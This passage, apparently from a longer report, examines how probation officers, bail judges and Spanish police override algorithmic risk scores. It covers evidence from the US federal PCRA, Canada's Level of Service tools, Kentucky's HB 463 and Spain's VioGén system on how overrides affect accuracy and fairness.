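The largest drop, to 0.51, was for sex-offence overrides and left the ranking barely better than random. But it is the weakest evidence about officers' judgement, because they put 93% of these people at the high level, so the levels barely ranked them. The fall from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides is better evidence, although 36% of those overrides had reasons that belonged in a policy category.

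The AUC can also miss mistakes. If officers wrongly raised everyone in a group by one level, the order within the group would stay the same, and so would the AUC. About three-quarters of the discretionary overrides for low-risk people raised them by one level. Comparing the arrest rates of people with and without overrides, as the 2016 study did, avoids this problem.

Lowenkamp, whom the courts hired in 2009 to develop the PCRA, co-wrote the 2020 study, so the finding that officers should defer to the tool more often comes partly from the person who built it. But the arrest records did not come from him, and studies of other tools have had similar results.

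### The Level of Service tools

The Level of Service instruments are risk assessments that Canadian probation and prison services use for adults and young people. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied about 26,000 people in Canada. Staff overrode the tool for 35.1% of those convicted of sex crimes and 15.1% of the rest. They raised the risk level for 14.9% of the whole sample and lowered it for 1.6%. The adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones. A later study by Wormith's team found the same loss of accuracy among Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people.

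*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a more recent study of Ontario's version of the tool, reports similar figures. Staff overrode 15.4% of assessments, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted less accurately than the original ones. Override rates varied with gender, race and offence.

Parent and colleagues (2022) note in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* that staff who assess young people are supposed to override the tool only in exceptional cases. But in one Canadian sample that Cohen and colleagues review, staff overrode it, always to a higher risk level, for 74% of those who had committed sexual offences and 42% of those who had committed other offences.

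Most of these studies can't show whether overrides are inaccurate in general or only when staff use them to raise the risk level. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) helps answer this because 144 of the 237 overrides it examined, in a sample of 3,646 people in Canada, lowered the level. The overrides still reduced accuracy. The title refers to an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Few of the overrides seem to have been based on such decisive information.

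The results vary between studies. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where staff used a different tool and overrode 7% of assessments, accuracy fell by an amount that could be due to chance. But none of the studies that Cohen and colleagues review found that overrides improved prediction.

### Ceilings on the override rate

Some guidance caps overrides at 10% of assessments, and some at 2% to 3%. Cohen and colleagues trace these limits to suggestions by the developers of risk tools, and say that nobody has yet worked out the best rate.

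The evidence gives little reason to trust the 10% figure. The federal service's override rate was close to it in both periods, at 9.4% and 10.6%, and the rate in Guay and Parent's sample was well below it, at 6.5%, yet accuracy fell in both places. A low rate limits the damage from bad overrides, but it doesn't improve the overrides that are still made.

A single ceiling also applies to policy and discretionary overrides alike, so an office that supervises many people convicted of sex offences could exceed 10% by following the policy manual's recommendations. An office could also stay at 5% even if all its overrides were mistaken. And a ceiling could discourage sound overrides, as Allegheny's monthly counts may have done.

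### Did the overrides make things worse?

There are three reasons, some stronger than others, to hesitate before concluding that the federal service would do better without overrides.

One possibility is that officers correctly picked out dangerous people, watched them closely and so prevented the crimes that would have proved them right. Cohen and colleagues reject this in the 2020 study because the arrest rate for everyone with an override is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That doesn't rule it out, because both sets of levels sort the same people with the same arrests. The overall rate would match however many crimes supervision had prevented.

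The 2016 figures give a better reason to doubt that the low-risk people whom officers raised to the high level really were high-risk. Police arrested 4% of them, compared with about 32% of people whose own scores put them at the high level. The two groups had about the same number of contacts with their officers (3.1 and 3.3 a month), so close supervision can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

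A smaller effect is harder to exclude. Officers might have picked people with a 6% risk and reduced it to 4%. But to explain the whole table, the benefit of supervision would have to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at three levels. *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders* (Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp, 2016) also reports that the federal service changed how it supervised low-risk people without compromising community safety, which makes a large hidden benefit less likely. No study has settled the question by randomly assigning levels of supervision.

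A stronger objection is that the overrides reflected policy as well as judgement. Much of the headline fall in accuracy, from 0.67 to 0.56, came from a policy that sent nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence to the same level, so it would be unfair to cite the fall as proof that probation officers have poor judgement. Discretionary overrides alone reduced accuracy much less, but they did not improve it.

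The remaining objection is that severity matters as well as likelihood. An officer may reasonably worry more about a 3% chance of a grave crime than a 20% chance of shoplifting. If the grave crime is ten times as bad, its expected harm is higher (0.3 against 0.2), yet the original PCRA score would put the shoplifter at a higher level. In the 2016 data, people whom officers raised to the high level were hardly more likely to be arrested for a violent crime, which gives this argument little support. But a year is a short time to look for rare crimes, and arrests miss crimes that nobody reports.

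The argument is strongest for people convicted over sexual images of children. The PCRA puts 97% of them at the two lowest risk levels, but it wasn't built to predict sexual offences. Cohen cites research in which about 12% of such people had an official record of sexual contact offences, while 55% admitted to one when asked. But only about 3% of those under federal supervision were arrested for a new sexual offence within three years. The courts tried to build a separate tool for this group and failed. A Canadian tool scored an AUC of 0.54 in a pilot with 195 people, nine of whom reoffended sexually. Officers therefore have no good score to rely on, but they also have no proven way to tell who in this group needs the closest supervision.

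In December 2017 the courts stopped requiring officers to place all of them at the highest levels, but this made little difference. Officers still overrode the score for 96% of the nearly 6,900 such people they assessed in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and placed almost all of them at the moderate or high level. Some of these assessments took place before the change, but too few to explain the high rate. Hardly any officers followed the score, although they could now do so without breaking a rule, and hardly any supervisors used their power to refuse the override.

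### What approval let through

The results of these studies cover only overrides that supervisors approved. The courts' researchers have not published how many requests supervisors refused. Supervisors may have refused many worse requests, or approved almost all of them.

Supervisors clearly didn't stop double-counting. In the 2020 data, more than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were things the PCRA already measured. A long history of drug abuse will probably strike a supervisor as a convincing reason for closer supervision, and the supervisor may not notice that it has already added points to the score. To catch this, the supervisor would have to ask what the officer knows that the 15 items leave out. Most of the federal justifications would fail that test, though Guay and Parent's broken leg would pass.

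Having to write a justification didn't deter these officers either. In the 2016 study, 45% of the overrides that officers had filed as discretionary were for policy reasons, so they could have just ticked a box. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officers felt a tick box left them no room to explain their decision. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, found writing similar justifications tedious.

The UK government's *Management Oversight Policy Framework* (2026) instead reduces countersigning by managers, and staff are expected to spend the time saved on "reflective practice supervision". If that means asking an officer to explain what the score leaves out, it could catch double-counting better than a signature does.

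Officers might work around a ban on overrides. Cohen and colleagues warn that they could supervise people more closely than their level calls for, or adjust the scoring to get the level they want. For example, a probation officer who can't override a score of 5 may be able to raise it to 6 by scoring one item higher.

The federal rule is equally strict about raising and lowering a person's supervision level, but raising it was far easier in practice. If an officer lowers the level and the person commits a serious crime, both the officer and the supervisor have their names on the decision. If the officer raises it needlessly, nothing happens that anyone would investigate, though it adds to officers' work. In the 2016 data, officers raised 1,271 low-risk people to the high level and had two more contacts a month with each of them than with other low-risk people, or about 2,500 extra contacts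 a month in total. Police arrested this group about as often as other low-risk people.

Some agencies have written the difference into their rules. An older policy of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., required a field visit and a criminal record check before an officer could lower someone's supervision level.

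Yet federal officers may have been at their best when lowering the level. By 2017 they had used discretionary overrides to move 175 people down to the low level, most of them from low/moderate. Police arrested 9.7% of them within two years. The rate was 20.6% among everyone who started at low/moderate and had a discretionary override, which nearly always raised their level. But 175 people is a small sample, and lighter supervision may have left some offences undetected. These may also have been unusually clear cases, since officers rarely proposed a lower level. The staff in Guay and Parent's study lowered levels much more readily, and their overrides made prediction worse.

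## Bail courts: judges who may depart from the score if they give a reason

Unlike a federal probation officer, who needs a supervisor's signature, a bail judge can depart from a risk score without anyone's approval. After an arrest, the judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, and can demand money as a condition of release. In 2011 Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463 (HB 463), which made release without money the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed could override the default by giving a reason. Kentucky's default was lenient, whereas Allegheny's trigger makes an investigation the default.

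### What the law required

The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment (KPRA), a checklist used to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Most of its points are for criminal history, such as an earlier failure to appear, and some are for the current charge or the lack of a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

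Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges learned a defendant's risk level. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the incident and the defendant, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer gave the risk level but not the points. Before HB 463, the officer could leave the level out of the call. Afterwards, the officer had to include it, and it came with a recommendation.

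The legislature used stronger language than the word "recommendation" suggests. Under the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes headed *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on either a promise to return or an unsecured bond, which the defendant pays only if they break its terms. The court "shall release" a moderate-risk defendant in the same way, but must consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing.

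Judges still had wide discretion to depart from the score. Under the section as enacted, the court assesses the defendant's risk of fleeing, missing trial or endangering others. The section doesn't mention the KPRA or any other score, so a judge who thought a "low" defendant was dangerous could find that the presumption of release didn't apply. A later text of the Kentucky Revised Statutes does require the court to consider the pretrial risk assessment.

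The legal duty to give reasons is also narrower than descriptions of the law suggest. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, judges had to give a reason for not following the recommendation. But the release section requires a written order only when a court refuses to free someone under a scheme that credits defendants with $100 towards bail for each day in jail. A companion section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) requires written reasons for denying release on some drug charges. In other cases, Albright reports, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". That takes much less effort than the comprehensive written justification that federal probation officers have to produce.

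### A large change in bail, a small change in release

Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, published an evaluation of the law in 2018. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory, and by more for low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Judges, Stevenson said, "were going back to their prior ways".

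The number of people who got out of jail changed even less. The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points. It would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendation in every case. Defendants who can afford bail get out whether or not the judge demands it, so many who benefited from the new terms would presumably have gone home anyway.

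Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. About 90% of the cases were low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges released defendants without payment, which she calls lenient bail, in 31% of those cases. The law raised that rate by about 15 points, so judges still overrode the recommendation to release without payment in more than half of them, by demanding money or ordering detention.

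Judges may have accepted the KPRA's risk scores but overridden its recommendations so often because they thought the legislature wanted to release too many defendants. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4, but the legislature chose scores below 14.

It isn't clear why the effect faded. Perhaps judges got into the habit of giving "flight risk" as their reason, since it took two words and, as far as these accounts show, nobody checked it. Kentucky also used that version of the KPRA only until June 2013, so the later years don't test the same score.

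A score can change judges' decisions, at least when a court first adopts it. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a score. Release without a financial bond increased and pretrial detention fell, apparently because of changes for poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but non-violent reoffending may have increased slightly.

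### Same risk level, different bail

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias* reports that after HB 463 took effect in Kentucky, judges were less likely to grant pretrial release to moderate-risk Black defendants than to moderate-risk white defendants.

Some of this difference could reflect who could afford bail, or differences between the cases. The moderate level runs from 6 to 13 points, so two people within it can have quite different records and charges. But a rule can't treat like cases alike if judges can set it aside with two words and do so more often for one group. In Allegheny, where closing a flagged report required a supervisor's agreement, the racial gap in investigations seems to have narrowed after the county introduced its default.

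The stated reasons wouldn't reveal such a pattern, because "flight risk" is a legitimate ground for refusing release and could apply to almost anybody. Finding the pattern requires comparing override rates across many similar defendants. That comparison needs a record of every recommendation and decision, but not of the reasons.

### Cover against blame

A recommendation could change a judge's decision by giving the judge information about the defendant or by changing what the judge stands to lose. Albright had an unusual opportunity to separate these effects in Kentucky, because judges there already had access to the risk levels before HB 463 and the calculation of those levels stayed the same. If recommendations only convey information, the new ones should have had no effect.

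In her model, a judge weighs the harm of jailing someone against the blame for releasing a person who then misses court or gets arrested. As an invented example, suppose that a demand for money keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge rates the harm of jailing someone at 1 and the blame for a bad release at 4. Demanding money then has an expected harm of 0.5, and release has an expected blame of 4 times the chance of misconduct. The judge should demand money whenever that chance is above 12.5%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the cut-off rises to 25%. Everyone whose chance of misconduct is between the two figures is then released without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

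This is the reverse of the penalty McLaughlin and Spiess describe for going against a recommendation, because here the judge suffers less for a mistake if it follows the recommendation.

Albright's main test compares defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 were much alike, but only those who scored 13 got the lenient recommendation. After the law, judges gave lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the boundary than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because defendants just above the boundary were more likely to have a felony conviction. That leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

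Some judges may not have heard the risk level until HB 463 made it compulsory, so the law may have given them new information along with the recommendation. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). Adjusting for the other 20% puts the recommendation's own effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

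She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily see were low risk without a tool. Even so, only 66% of them got lenient bail before the law. The recommendation raised that rate by about 15 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the information it gives them. They are weaker evidence about the role of blame, which Albright infers from the pattern of decisions and does not measure. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because the statute said "shall", and others may have done so to avoid having to give a reason. In a version of the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more broadly of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which would fit any of these explanations. Albright's pre-law data also cover less than three months,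 so the estimate of the earlier gap is imprecise.

She does give examples of officials who seem to think about blame. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a person given low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

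If blame does affect judges' decisions, a lenient default can correct a bias toward harshness that permission to be lenient cannot. Federal probation officers had that permission and hardly ever used it. A legislature that recommends release takes some of the responsibility if the released person commits a serious crime. The same mechanism makes a harsh recommendation dangerous, because a judge who releases someone against it is more open to blame than one who had no recommendation.

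### Judging overrides when the defendant stays in jail

None of this shows whether the judges' overrides were right. Researchers can count the released defendants who missed court or were arrested. They can't know what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the records can't show whether detaining a low-risk defendant was a mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) get around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. Their method relies on defendants there being assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people.

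Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score. Suppose that strict judges release 60% of them, and 10% of those released go on to miss court or get arrested. More lenient judges release 80%, and the figure is 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everybody in the group would see about 16%. That is an estimate of the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce if it released everyone up to that score. (These numbers are invented too, and the real estimates use many judges.)

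The next step is to choose the score at which the algorithm would release the same share of all defendants as a particular judge does. If the judge's released defendants have a misconduct rate of 18% and the algorithm's would have 16%, the judge has chosen worse. With the release rate fixed, a judge who overrides the tool only out of a general preference for releasing more or fewer people would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. Only judges who disagree with the tool about *which* defendants are risky can do better or worse.

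On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The skilled judges were similar to the rest in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. They also overrode the tool about as often, at similar scores and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates would not have identified them. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

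Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information on file. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they used something relevant that was not on file. The other judges did worse than the predictions, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

The second clue is how judges reacted after recently hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, although the risk had not detectably changed. The skilled judges largely ignored such cases. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

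### A trial of the Public Safety Assessment

More than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violence. The scores are based on age and roughly eight facts about criminal history.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. If both scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag, the recommendation was release on a signature bond, a signed promise to return. If there was a flag or a score of 6, it was cash bail of $1,000 or more. In all other cases, it was a smaller cash bail.

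Case assignment lasted about 30 months. The 2020 analysis covers 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months, with two years of follow-up. Little changed, based on percentages calculated from its case counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 people) | Judge saw the PSA (948 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
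| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA may have been more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on existing racial bias against non-white men.

The trial is a reason not to assume that showing judges a score improves bail decisions, but it doesn't show that the PSA is useless. With groups of this size, the simple 95% margin of error on new criminal activity is about four percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed an improvement as large as the 2.4 points that the mid-Atlantic judges were giving up.

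### How far this supports restricting judges

These studies can support a serious argument for restricting overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, letting the algorithm choose whom to release would cut misconduct by about 24 cases per 1,000 people released, without jailing more people. Restriction might also be fairer. The less skilled judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so their decisions were less accurate without being racially fairer. Kentucky's experience also shows that requiring a reason does little to hold judges to a recommendation, since judges there overrode it in most cases and drifted back towards their old practice.

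But the mid-Atlantic result supports only the algorithm's *ranking* of defendants at each judge's own release rate, not the official recommendations, which also fix how many people go to jail. A court that banned overrides would impose both the ranking and the number jailed. In Kentucky that would have meant releasing another 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. That may have been a good idea, but a study of predictive skill can't establish it. In Dane County a ban might have been too harsh. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary incarceration.

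The outcome these studies measure, misconduct, also leaves out some of what judges weigh. It includes both missed hearings and violent assaults, though no judge would treat them as equal. This objection has limited force in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, because they got similar results with different definitions of misconduct and judges there may legally consider only information that bears on that risk. It has more force in Dane County, where judges must also consider other factors listed in the statute, such as ties to the community. Holding the release rate fixed also doesn't capture the harm of detention, because one person can lose a job and a home after a week in jail while another loses much less.

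A ban on overrides would improve the decisions of nine judges in ten but worsen those of the skilled minority, who already do better than the score alone. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit every decision-maker. In principle, a court could measure its judges' performance and restrict only those who do badly, but it would need a great many decisions from each judge, and judges would probably resist a system that gave colleagues of the same rank different powers.

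A supervisor-only rule avoids that difficulty by giving the power to override to a few senior people, on the assumption that they are more skilled. But among these judges, those who beat the algorithm had no more experience than those who did worse than chance.

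## Police protection in Spain: a risk level that officers seldom change

When Spanish police assess the danger a violent partner poses to a woman, their software computes a risk level. Officers can raise this level without asking a supervisor, but they can't lower it. By the usual estimate, they keep the computed level about 95% of the time.

The software is part of VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007 to estimate whether a man whom police know to have abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. National and local police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces. Elia (2026) reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* that the system held 106,992 active cases, those the police were following, in November 2026.

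### From a questionnaire to a level of protection

The officer who takes the report fills in a form, using the woman's account and any evidence from police records, witnesses and documents. The version introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, as Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains. They cover the violence itself, the man's behaviour, the woman's circumstances and aggravating factors. Each indicator has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those that are present. On the previous form, a total above 21.886 meant medium risk and a total above 34.715 meant high risk. The designers set these cut-offs partly to suit the resources available for protecting women.

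A protocol from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the interior ministry's security department, sets the current rules. Each risk level requires the police to take certain measures immediately, in addition to those for the levels below.

| Level | Some of the required measures | Next routine assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Safety advice, a 24-hour contact number, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
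| Medium | An interview in person, occasional checks at her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random surveillance of the man, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

VioGén therefore has a mandatory threshold at every step, whereas Allegheny's original trigger had only one. An officer who cannot arrange the measures must tell those who control staff and equipment, and record the problem in the system.

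### Up but not down

Under the protocol, officers may raise the level at the end of an assessment if they see signs that the form's indicators don't reflect and think the woman needs more protection because of them. The same applies to later assessments. Neither rule requires a supervisor's approval or a written justification, though officers can add comments. An American federal probation officer needs both to make the same kind of change.

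The condition about signs outside the form sensibly guards against double-counting, which was common in the probation overrides. It also lets an officer act on a "broken leg", a decisive fact the formula doesn't include. But suppose a man has threatened to kill his wife, and the software computes a low level even though the officer ticked the box for death threats. On a strict reading of the rule, the officer has no ground for raising the level, however absurd it seems, because the form has already counted the threat.

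An officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it until another assessment produces a lower one. Officers can redo the first form until they send the file to court, which they must do within 72 hours. If the software has marked a medium- or high-risk case as potentially lethal, officers must wait at least seven days before the first follow-up assessment. According to the protocol, this wait prevents the level from falling sharply at a critical time.

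Supervisors thus have no formal part in overrides, but raising a risk level still creates work. Moving a woman from low to medium risk commits the police to visits and checks, which the officer's own unit may have to carry out. By contrast, an Allegheny screener who sends a low-scoring report for investigation passes the work to somebody else.

### What VioGén 2 changed

The 2025 protocol took effect on 30 June, together with a new version of the software, VioGén 2. Under the protocol, officers make the final decision and may disagree with the system, but they can only raise the risk level it assigns. Officers could already override the system in this way, as Eticas described in 2022.

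The larger change was at the bottom of the scale. VioGén had a fifth level, "no apreciado", for cases where the assessment found no particular risk. In 2021 it covered 45% of active cases. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad has abolished it, making low the minimum, and acknowledges in the protocol that some women at that level were later assaulted, sometimes seriously. The change removes a misleading label without requiring an override, but the first measure listed for low risk is the same guidance that any member of the public would get.

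Under the protocol, the police can close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and the officer judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. They must first have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her risk after the first court hearing. Some cases get at least three months of extra supervision before closure, including those rated medium or higher in the past three months, those marked as potentially lethal in the past year, and those with at least two further reports in the first six months. A woman whom the software rated low from the start, and who hasn't reported the man again, meets none of these conditions, so if that rating was wrong, she also misses the safeguard against closing her case too early.

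### Where the 95% comes from

Eticas attributes the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also cites a 2014 study. The data must therefore come from VioGén's first seven years, before the 2019 form and well before VioGén 2. Where they cite the figure, neither organisation says how many assessments it covers or in which months officers made them. It is a historical estimate, and there is no good reason to quote it as the 2026 rate.

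The 95% figure is a share of cases, though Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter the score. The figure would be the same whether every officer raised the level in one case in twenty or a few officers made nearly all the changes.

### An audit from outside

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, first asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never accepted. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government had still not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness or let outside auditors examine the algorithm.

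Eticas therefore studied VioGén from outside, with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence. It interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, surveyed seven lawyers, and examined public records on women killed by partners or former partners. Over 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it soon after being attacked, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level.

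These interviews show how a wrong answer can get into the form, but not how often this happens. Eticas found the women through the foundation's network, and acknowledges in a summary on the AI Incident Database that its sample is not representative. Eticas lists earlier police reports and protection orders among the contents of the homicide records, but not VioGén levels, so the records can't show how many of the women had a level that was too low. They do show that of 475 women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions VioGén covers, only 126 had reported the man, so VioGén had no chance to prevent the other 349 killings.

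### The ministry's evidence and replies

To build and test the form that preceded the 2019 version, researchers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in the autumn of 2015, until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the cases and checked it on the rest. A 2017 study led by Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has helped run VioGén since its early years, put the form's AUC, the ranking measure used in the probation studies, between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that if one woman was attacked again and another was not, the form ranked them the wrong way round between about a fifth and a third of the time, which is respectable for a tool of this kind. However, the police can count only the attacks they hear about, and Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it.

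Predicting murder is harder. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that about one in 10,000 women who report abuse is later killed. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has advised VioGén from the beginning, argues that people should judge the system by its ability to predict new assaults, because killings are so rare.

Critics may have been dissatisfied because 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had been rated at one of the two lowest risk levels, according to a leaked judicial document cited by AlgorithmWatch. But those levels contained 94% of all active cases in 2015, so about 14 of the 15 victims would have come from them even if the levels had no connection with murder. The figure is therefore no evidence that VioGén rated future murder victims as especially safe, or that it could pick them out. Fifteen deaths are too few to support a stronger conclusion,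 and protection may have saved some women at the higher levels.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, built from cases that had ended in homicide. It can raise the risk level automatically and flag a case to the judge and prosecutor as potentially lethal. López Ossorio said high-risk cases almost doubled with the new form and extreme-risk cases also rose. The new formula thus raised risk levels, which officers had seldom done themselves. He declined to disclose how the team had built the second scale.

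The ministry has since contracted a team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche to validate and recalibrate the system, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). The team's director says the ministry set one non-negotiable condition, that an algorithm cannot decide alone. In El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026), López Ossorio expects the ministry to drop indicators that no longer matter statistically and to add others, including attempted strangulation and attacks during pregnancy.

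### Low ratings that stood

In September 2016 a woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, asked the police for a protection order against her husband. She didn't get one, because he had no criminal record and officers concluded that she faced little risk. The following month he stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children.

On 30 September 2020 Spain's National Court ruled that the Guardia Civil, a national police force, had given her "inadequate" protection. The court awarded €70,000 to each child and €20,000 to each of her parents, The Local reports. The interior ministry had to pay the total of €180,000, according to Courthouse News.

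Among legal scholars, Estévez Mendoza calls the fault a calculation error in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, while the title of Magro Servet's *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (2021) refers to defective control of the risk assessment. The difference matters for prevention because a better formula might correct a miscalculation, but defective control means that somebody should have questioned the result. The ruling made the state pay for failing to protect her, which gives the ministry a reason to check low ratings but does less to change the incentives of an officer deciding whether to raise one.

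AlgorithmWatch describes a case in which a low police rating influenced a judge's decision. In February 2018 Itziar P., a psychologist in Castellón, went to the police with recordings of her husband's threats. In one he said, "I will take away from you what you love most." She also said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter and smashed the two-year-old's buggy. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, and the police report rated the risk as low. She asked a judge to stop the father from seeing the girls. The judge refused, partly because of that rating. In September he killed both children while they were staying with him, and then himself.

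The low level might have been defensible as an estimate of whether he would attack *her* again, which was the risk VioGén assessed. But the judge needed to know whether the girls were safe with him, and the ministry did not add an assessment of the risk to children until 2019.

A trigger for high scores would not have helped in either case, because there was no warning to dismiss. VioGén's potentially-lethal flag gives limited help, because it draws on the same form. A senior judicial official told AlgorithmWatch about a woman who was too frightened to report anything except that her husband had taken her car keys. He killed her the next day. The risk score and the flag would probably both have missed the danger, since neither can count violence that nobody has mentioned. An officer might have noticed her fear, which is the kind of sign the override exists for.

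A killing does not prove that the rating was wrong. In April 2026 a man in Córdoba killed his former wife, Tulia, an hour before a court hearing. VioGén had rated her at medium risk. El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) reports that a judge had ordered him to stay 500 metres away from her, and that she had declined a police escort to court. The ministry replied that VioGén is not infallible and that zero risk does not exist. That is true, but it would also be true if officers never looked past the computed level.

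### What 95% agreement can show

Override rates are ambiguous everywhere, and VioGén's is even harder to interpret because officers can only raise the risk level. Cases where an officer thought the level was too high count toward the 95%, along with cases where the officer agreed. Officers also see the computed level before deciding, whereas Allegheny makes screeners commit to their own ratings first. The Spanish figure therefore doesn't distinguish officers who reached the same view independently from those who accepted the computed level.

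*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) nevertheless describes VioGén as a case of automation bias, in which officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. The 95% figure can't establish this because it doesn't measure how often officers left the level unchanged when they had a warning sign that the form missed. The 5% figure also isn't unusually low, since American probation officers made discretionary overrides in about 3% of assessments.

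Training and workload are better grounds for concern. The officer who takes the report makes the first assessment and does not have to be a specialist. In 2017 the Guardia Civil had 654 agents in its teams for women and children, while in 2020 more than 16,000 of its members could use VioGén. An officer with little experience of partner violence has less basis for questioning the computed level. Eticas also cites Estévez Mendoza's observation that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic increased their workload, but says it has no data on how workload affects women's protection.

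Raising the risk level in more cases would not necessarily help the women in greatest danger. Suppose officers raise it in 500 of every 10,000 cases, and one of those 10,000 women will be killed. If officers chose cases at random, they would have a one in twenty chance of raising her level. Even if they were ten times better than chance, they would miss her half the time.

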